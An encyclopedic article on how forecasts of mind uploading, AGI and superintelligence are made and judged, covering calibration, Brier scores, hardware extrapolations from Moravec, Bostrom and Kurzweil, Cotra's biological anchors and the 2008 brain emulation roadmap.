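# Forecasts of mind uploading and superintelligence, their accuracy, and the fear of misuse

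## What is being forecast and how a forecast can be tested

Mind uploading is a proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer by building a working model of that person's brain. Superintelligence is a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. For decades, futurists, engineers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and professional forecasters have predicted dates for both, and people have also feared that someone would use either one maliciously. The predicted dates are hard to check because many are still in the future and people disagree about what would count as either event.

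### Uploading, emulation and simulation

The technical basis of mind uploading is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, describes this as a computer model of a brain that matches the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Researchers have to choose the level because nobody yet knows which details matter. A model might track only the firing of each neuron, or go down to individual proteins. Mind uploading is narrower. It means emulating a particular person's brain to carry over that person's memories and character, and the result is called an upload. A model that behaved like a generic human being would be a whole brain emulation but not an upload.

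An emulation reproduces the internal causes of a system's outputs, while a simulation need only match the outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

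In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t and I its inputs. A rule f produces the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g produces the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. They concede that this is too strict for brains, which probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even a tiny initial difference would eventually make the copy diverge. They suggest settling for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

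Sandberg and Bostrom also list levels of success, in ascending order. The lower levels are a parts list, a complete scan, a model that behaves like a typical member of the species, and a model recognisably of one individual, with most of that individual's memories and skills. The three more ambitious levels are filling the person's social role, having the person's conscious experiences, and being a true continuation of the person. In the limiting case, the test for the social role is a personalised Turing test, which the copy passes if people who know the original cannot tell its answers from the original's. A good enough simulation might also pass that test, at least briefly. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the top three levels poorly understood and hard to measure, and concentrate on the lower ones. But the top levels are much of what draws people to uploading, since they include survival.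 A forecaster who gives a year for "uploading" may mean something that a laboratory could check or something that perhaps no experiment could settle.

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a "whole brain" emulation if it includes at least 90% of the original's neurons and meets minimum requirements for features such as wiring, cell types and the brain's capacity to change. A model that qualifies could still be inaccurate.

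### Machines at and above human level

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system at or above human level across a wide range of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. OpenAI refers to "most economically valuable work". Some forecasters require a system that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors divide intelligence into ten domains taken from the psychology of human ability, and on their scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Other writers look only at effects, and use a related term, transformative AI, for AI that causes a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

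Surveys of researchers tend to use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, coined it to avoid arguments over "human level", and defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later thought they should have explained whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most people work in. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the name but used a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. A date for HLMI from one survey is therefore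 not comparable with a date from the other. Sarma and colleagues, whose review was largely drafted by language models under human direction, at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to Grace and colleagues' results.

Small changes in wording can also shift the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The aggregate answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why they differ. Only the respondents asked about occupations thought through particular jobs beforehand, which may have made them more cautious.

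Superintelligence lies above all of these thresholds, and its definition is even looser, because "greatly" and "nearly every" have no numbers attached. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem from the 19th century. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the entrepreneur Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that machines still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

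Checking the proof would not end this argument, because the answer depends on the threshold for superintelligence. If the threshold is every task that people do, LeCun's example is enough to refute Musk. If it covers only intellectual work, driving may be irrelevant, but one theorem, however hard, is weak evidence of superiority in nearly every field. Claims about AGI raised a similar problem two months earlier, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both suggested that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Popular usage does not supply a clear definition either. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of AGI has shifted since it was a term in technical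 papers, and Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects to executives who simply relabel AI.

### What a checkable forecast needs

A checkable forecast has a defined event, a date, a probability and stated criteria for judging whether the event has happened. Old forecasts often lack several of these. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review of past forecasting exercises, contrasts two predictions for the year 2000. One, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million. The other, from 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The first can be checked against measurements, but the second is too vague to tell whether a machine that played excellent chess and did nothing else would count. Recent statements can be just as hard to judge. In October 2026 Alex Turner,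 a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, but the remark, as NDTV reported it, included no probability and no test.

A forecast has to specify a stage as well as a capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects the economy. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be correct.

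A resolution rule must also specify the conditions of any test. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. On these scores, a forecast that some model would pass 90% in 2026 would be true only if the rule allowed the second set-up. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public submit predictions, need criteria precise enough to verify, but these tend to be narrower and easier to meet than the broad idea behind them. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates for AGI too early.

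### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy happen. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. As Muehlhauser notes, anyone can do it by giving heads a 50% chance on each of many coin tosses.

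The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on each forecast. In its common form it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For an event that does not happen, a 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01 and a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for both outcomes and doubles these figures, so scores from different studies may be on different scales.)

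Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance, and reports 30%, can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The score does not correct for the difficulty of the questions. Weather forecasters may score better than forecasters of social movements because weather is easier to predict, so a fair comparison needs people who answered the same questions.

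Forecasts of uploading can hardly be scored with this formula yet. Nobody has uploaded a person, laboratories are still working towards emulations of much smaller animals, and many of the forecast dates are decades away. Even if uploading arrived tomorrow, each forecaster would have only one score, which is far too little to judge calibration. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about AGI, which they treat as a one-time event on which no forecaster has a track record. Forecasts of superintelligence are hard to score because people can dispute whether it has happened. Someone who had given it a 90% chance of arriving by the end of November 2026 would score 0.01 if Musk was right and 0.81 if LeCun was.

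### What non-arrival can teach

When a forecast date passes without the event, that gives some evidence about the forecast, though usually less than critics think. Suppose an optimist gave uploading a 50% chance by 2025 and a doubter gave it 5%. The optimist then gave non-arrival a 50% chance and the doubter gave it 95%, so non-arrival favours the doubter by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1. A reader who trusted the two equally beforehand should now be about 66% confident that the doubter had the better model. A reader who began 80% confident in the optimist's model should still be about 68% confident in it.

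The Brier scores, 0.25 for the optimist and 0.0025 for the doubter, differ by a factor of 100, but they are penalties and do not measure the weight of the evidence. That weight depends mostly on how confident the optimist was. The same non-arrival would favour the doubter by 95 to 1 if the optimist had said 99%, but only slightly if the optimist had said 10%.

### Four indirect tests

Forecasters can be judged only by indirect tests, because direct scores are missing and a single failure of the technology to arrive on time is weak evidence. The four available tests are dates already missed, the same author's other predictions, intermediate milestones, and revisions over time.

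Several missed dates are stronger evidence than one if the events are unrelated. If the optimist and the doubter had disagreed in the same way on five unrelated events, and none had happened by the predicted date, the evidence would favor the doubter by 1.9 to the fifth power, or about 25 to 1. Five writers who took the same date from the same growth curve have made something close to one mistake, so their misses add little to the evidence from a single miss.

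An author who predicts uploading around mid-century has often made other predictions that were due sooner, and these can provide enough cases for a rough estimate of the author's calibration. It is uncertain how far that estimate applies to the uploading forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions and poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones, and a long list of easy successes is weak evidence.

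Milestones test whether progress towards the event is going as forecast. For uploading, Sandberg and Bostrom's lower levels can be used this way, since a detailed scan of a brain has to come before a model built from it. For AI, Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for forecasts on 39 separate tasks, from folding laundry to solving a long-standing mathematical problem. The aggregate forecast for the mathematical problem was 27 years, and Alpöge's announcement came after three years. Whether it would count, even with the proof confirmed, again depends on how the question is resolved, because he and Claude worked together. Milestones can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is if the easy ones come first. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if there were no level of detail below which the brain's finer workings could safely be ignored. Better scanning alone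 would not remove that obstacle.

Revisions are the hardest of the four to interpret. The aggregate date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 a year later. The larger shift may have been a sensible response to a remarkable year, or a sign that the earlier answers had little basis. Dates can also keep receding without the forecaster having made a mistake. Someone who gives an event a steady 3% chance each year will always place the median date, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, about 23 years ahead. An optimist who had given 50% by 2025 and 75% by 2040 should, once 2025 has passed without the event, give 50% by 2040. Repeated revisions in one direction are better evidence against a forecaster when they are larger than waiting alone would explain, because they suggest the forecaster has been slow to respond to new information.

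## Dates derived from the growth of computing power

One way to predict when machine intelligence will arrive is to estimate how many operations a second a brain performs, then extrapolate the price of computing to find the year when a machine that powerful will fit a given budget. Other people can check the estimate and the trend long before that year, which they cannot do with a guess. It is much harder to check the further assumption that such a machine will soon have software that makes it a mind.

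The arithmetic takes one line:

years to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required power / present power)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A machine that has to become a thousand times more powerful needs about ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes 15 years at 18 months per doubling and 25 years at 30 months. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power therefore moves the date by the same 15 or 25 years. This shift is small relative to the error, which helps explain how people who disagree enormously about the brain can arrive at similar dates. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect, because it multiplies the entire predicted wait.

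### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that machines would not stay at human level for long. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". One objection was that a machine with ordinary human intelligence would be pointless, since people can make new brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

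Good considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but he did not derive the date. The closest he came to a calculation was a price of a hundred billion dollars for simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, and he expected only a small fraction of that money to be forthcoming. The century ended without the machine, which counts only slightly against someone who had claimed no more than better-than-even odds. His description of the machine has held up better than his date. He expected a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by reward and punishment and skilled in language, which is a fair description of today's language models. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.)

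An intelligence explosion requires each machine to improve on the last by a large enough step. Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* works through a case where this fails, in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% better than itself (√2 is 1.41). The next step would be 19%, and the gains would level off at twice the first machine's intelligence. Naam's exponent and Good's belief that the steps stay large are both assumptions, and nobody has measured how the difficulty grows. Naam's calculation also leaves out extra hardware, which could keep improving the machines after better design no longer did.

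### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain, and later forecasters kept using his estimate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is well understood and robot-vision programs do something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

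The scaling step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec tried to check the total against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its specialised chess chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. Nobody had measured that efficiency, and one thirtieth is the value that makes the two figures agree, so the check adds little support for his total.

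Moravec's total, divided among 100 billion neurons, is 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His total is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, such a program would simulate a brain without emulating it, so the total is of little use for predicting when uploading will be possible.

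Moravec set the price at $1,000. He reasoned that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do what a person can do, so human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" were cheap. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS to run on in 1998, a rough stand-in for the power of an affordable machine. Going from 500 to 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. The formula gives a date of about 2016 if capacity doubles every 12 months, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24 months. Moravec said that the hardware would arrive in home computers before 2030.

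He also attributed the failure of earlier optimists to a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers were short of funds and kept working with machines of about 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain. Once the power available to them began to double every year, programs started to read text and recognise speech. This is a reasonable account of why the early work disappointed people, but it does not establish that hardware was the only thing missing, since researchers' methods improved over the same years.

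### Vinge's window and the uncertainty about the brain

Five years earlier, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, "based largely" on the trend in hardware. He borrowed the word singularity for a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. A critic had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge added calendar dates and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2005–2030 range has not yet ended. He gave no probability for either forecast. He also counted people closely coupled to computers, and networks together with their users, as possible forms of superhuman intelligence, which would make it hard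 to agree on whether he was right.

Vinge's own evidence should have led him to give a wider range of dates. He described a 1992 workshop at which a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, and that computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every 18 months, hardware to match the brain would be about 15 years away on the first view and 50 on the second. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of 10 to 40 years. Vinge also expected the software to need a lot of trial and error, and thought that thinking machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. His range of only 25 years therefore had to cover uncertainty about both the wait for hardware and the further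 wait for software.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimated when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as the lower limit. His upper limit was roughly 10¹⁷, based on 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) carrying 100 signals a second of about 5 bits. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months. Ordinary AI researchers might have to wait up to a decade longer for the same power. He did not trust the trend for more than about fifteen years, and offered a "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to supply the software.

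Growth in computing power would also matter after the first human-level program or upload. Bostrom pointed out that a human-level program would think twice as fast on a machine twice as fast, even if nobody improved the program. An upload could gain speed in the same way, so uploading is one possible route to superintelligence. Vinge called greater speed alone "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never have a human insight.

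### Kurzweil's curve and his dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, made this kind of forecast famous. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the rate of growth was increasing. He expected Moore's law, the trend towards ever smaller transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and another technology to take over, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

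Kurzweil claimed that this acceleration is a general feature of technology, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. *Singularity is Near Appendix*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, begins with a simple model. Let W be the stock of knowledge about building computers and V the computing power that a unit of money buys. Kurzweil takes V to be proportional to W. If computing power in turn adds to knowledge at a rate proportional to V, then W grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. This conclusion depends on each addition to knowledge raising computing power by as much as the last. If V rose only with the square root of W, computing power would grow linearly.

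Kurzweil used a higher estimate of the brain's computing power than Moravec did. In Edge's *The Singularity*, a talk from the early 2000s, he put it at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much in about twenty years. His 2001 essay gives a figure for testing this forecast with the formula: every day added one MIPS to what $1,000 would buy. If power doubled yearly, $1,000 must have bought about 365 MIPS at the time. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second from there takes nearly 26 doublings, which gives a date of about 2027 with yearly doubling and about 2065 with a doubling every 30 months. His forecast of the early 2020s therefore required the doubling time to shorten a little further.

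Kurzweil based his dates for minds on rapid progress in studying the brain as well as on hardware. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human being can, and 2045 for the Singularity, when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. For uploading, his 2005 book gave the end of the 2030s as a conservative date. It allowed 10¹⁶ calculations a second for reproducing what a brain does and 10¹⁹ for uploading a particular person, a difference of ten doublings by the formula. Kurzweil's consistency about 2029 and 2045 doesn't show that they are accurate, because a forecaster can keep a date for decades without any evidence confirming it. His many shorter-range predictions, which people have graded, are a better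 guide to his accuracy.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The hardware forecasts were largely right. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure within the predicted period. Home computers followed in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second at standard precision. The comparison is inexact because Moravec counted instructions rather than arithmetic operations, and the card reaches its full speed only on work that it can split into many parallel streams, although brain-like computation probably suits it. Allowing for these differences, Moravec was right about the decade and within a factor of about two on the price.

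At $1,000 for 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, the card is still short of Kurzweil's larger target of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 400, or nearly nine doublings. Lower-precision arithmetic would narrow the gap but not close it. Between his 2001 figure of 365 MIPS and the card in 2025, computing power doubled about 17 times in 24 years, or once every 17 months. That is fast compared with almost any other industry, but the doubling time rose above a year instead of getting shorter.

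Passing the threshold did not by itself produce a mind. Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in 2005 and no major one in 2008, when he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. His 1998 paper had argued for expecting it by then, and he explained that he had never meant to deny that one could also argue against it. Raw computing power was at most a necessary condition. Kurzweil had acknowledged at Edge that whether the software would exist was the more controversial question, and his best-known critics concentrated on it.

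### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* called "The Singularity Isn't Near". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these was likely by 2045. They believed that science would have to speed up massively to reach a detailed understanding of the brain, because researchers had only begun to understand it.

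They also gave a reason to expect progress to slow down, which they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they said that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman similarly said that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience, and that the same stimulus never produces the same signals twice.

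Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book that Allen's title mocked. He disputed the claim that software lags behind hardware. He reported that computers solved one planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with faster processors accounting for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. Against the complexity brake, he argued that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome that specifies it. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that concerning the brain, and concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times.

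The planning problem is a single, precisely defined example, so it is weak evidence of how fast people would discover the principles of thought. The genome argument is better, but it limits only the information needed to grow some human brain. An adult's memories and character come largely from experience, and the genome does not contain them. This hardly matters for general AI because, as Kurzweil noted, a machine can learn from experience too. But an upload of a particular person has to include that person's memories and character, so Allen and Greaves's brake remains a serious obstacle to uploading even if Kurzweil was right about AI.

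Since 2011, AI has advanced mostly by the last of the three routes, with researchers training neural networks on very large amounts of data without first having a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware needed a software breakthrough, but too pessimistic about achieving one without neuroscience. Kurzweil was right that software could improve quickly, but brain science has contributed much less to that improvement than he expected.

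### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, produced the most elaborate form of the method in 2020. Her report, usually known as "biological anchors", estimates the computing power needed to train a transformative model, whereas Moravec estimated the power needed to run a mind. As she explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she used the date when somebody could afford to train such a model as a proxy for the date of transformative AI. This partly answers Allen and Greaves's objection, because nobody has to write the software of a mind if a large enough training run can find it.

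The first step is familiar. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She then needed the total computation for training a model of roughly comparable ability, and used several biological quantities, the anchors, to estimate it:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations.
- Three neural-network anchors start from a model about as powerful as a brain and estimate its training from how the need for data grows with a model's size. They differ in the horizon, meaning how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well.
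- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- The evolution anchor is the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations.

She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, and projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount people would spend on one training run. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor, a gap of about 56 doublings. Falling prices alone would take 140 years to close it if prices halved every 30 months, which is close to the rate she assumed. Most of the precision in the final date therefore has to come from the weights, which are matters of judgement.

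The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the results for the range of assumptions that Cotra considered reasonable. Her median was 2090 on conservative assumptions, 2050 on her best guess and 2040 on aggressive ones, and the chance by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%. The choice of model mattered even more. The research organisation Epoch AI compared her model with four others, including one based on whole brain emulation, and all four had later medians, from 2064 to beyond the year 3000.

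In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. The passage of time alone would have pushed her median later than it had been two years before, but it moved about ten years earlier. This was mainly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough.

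Events have supported the last of these changes. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next fragment of text, which is about as short a horizon as possible, and the ability they gained this way carried over to much longer tasks. Cotra's assumption about algorithms now looks too cautious. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years, but later estimates for language models put the halving time nearer to eight months, which over ten years means about fifteen halvings instead of four. The lifetime anchor, to which she gave little weight, set the requirement too low. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times the computation in a human childhood, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Either brains learn much more efficiently than these models do, or the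 comparison was a poor one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, thinks biological computation was never a good basis for dating AI. In an essay calling the approach "the trick that never works", he argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation that commissioned Cotra's report, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the report useful. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, used it to set outer limits on the date. If even as much computation as all of evolution used might become affordable within a century or so, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is much further off. Faster progress in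 algorithms strengthens that argument by bringing the limit closer. The argument still assumes that training at that scale would work, and it gives no limit for uploading, because no amount of training can supply a scan of a particular person's brain.

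## Dates derived from the steps that uploading requires

Uploading requires a brain scan, a working model of the brain, and enough computing power, so some forecasters have estimated when each step will be ready and used the latest date as their forecast. This method shows which assumptions the forecast depends on, but it requires estimates for work that nobody has yet tried at the scale of a human brain.

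### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their report, subtitled *A Roadmap*, after a May 2007 workshop in Oxford for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They divided uploading into three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image the slices with an electron microscope. This would destroy the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the workshop's consensus was that each point in the image should measure 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Translating the images into a model would mostly be done by software, which would correct distortions, trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify the types of cell and estimate how each part behaves. The model would be a database of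 parts and their settings. A computer would then run it, updating every part thousands of times a second. The computer would also simulate a body and surroundings, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to need far less computing power than the brain.

They argued that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they had a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If so, uploading avoids some of the slow theoretical work that Allen and Greaves thought would delay it, although researchers would still need accurate rules for the parts.

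Sandberg and Bostrom stated their assumptions openly:

- A computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour.
- Researchers can understand the parts well enough to model them, and can build a computer big enough to run the model.
- The model needs only the brain and some of the body.
- The brain has what they called scale separation, meaning that a model can leave out its finest details.

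A laser has scale separation, meaning that a model of its light can be accurate without following each atom. Turbulent fluid does not, since small eddies keep affecting large ones. Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles. A conscious emulation requires the further assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts this. In *Everything and more* (2022), he offers some considerations in favour of a biological theory of consciousness and concludes that optimism about emulation may be misplaced.

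### A year for each level of detail

The roadmap has eleven levels of emulation, from models of whole mental functions down to quantum physics. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and processing that most of them need, then extrapolated computer prices to find the earliest year when $1 million would buy enough. Level 5, for example, divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per time step, with 10,000 steps a second, so the whole emulation needs 10²² operations a second.

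| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Operations a second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | by 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ions within each neuron | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
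| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell they are | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The two columns of processing dates differ mainly because processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century". Emulations of simple mammals would come one or two decades earlier, because a mouse has only about a thousandth as many synapses as a human. The supercomputer column easily supports the mid-century date for humans,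 but the ordinary-computer column supports it only for a project that spends a billion dollars, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049.

The supercomputer column also seems to contain a mistake. It is for machines costing $1 million, but it begins in 2008 with Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost about $100 million according to the roadmap's appendix. Correcting for this hundredfold difference in price adds a little over seven years to every date in the column and moves level 5 from 2033 to about 2041, still before mid-century.

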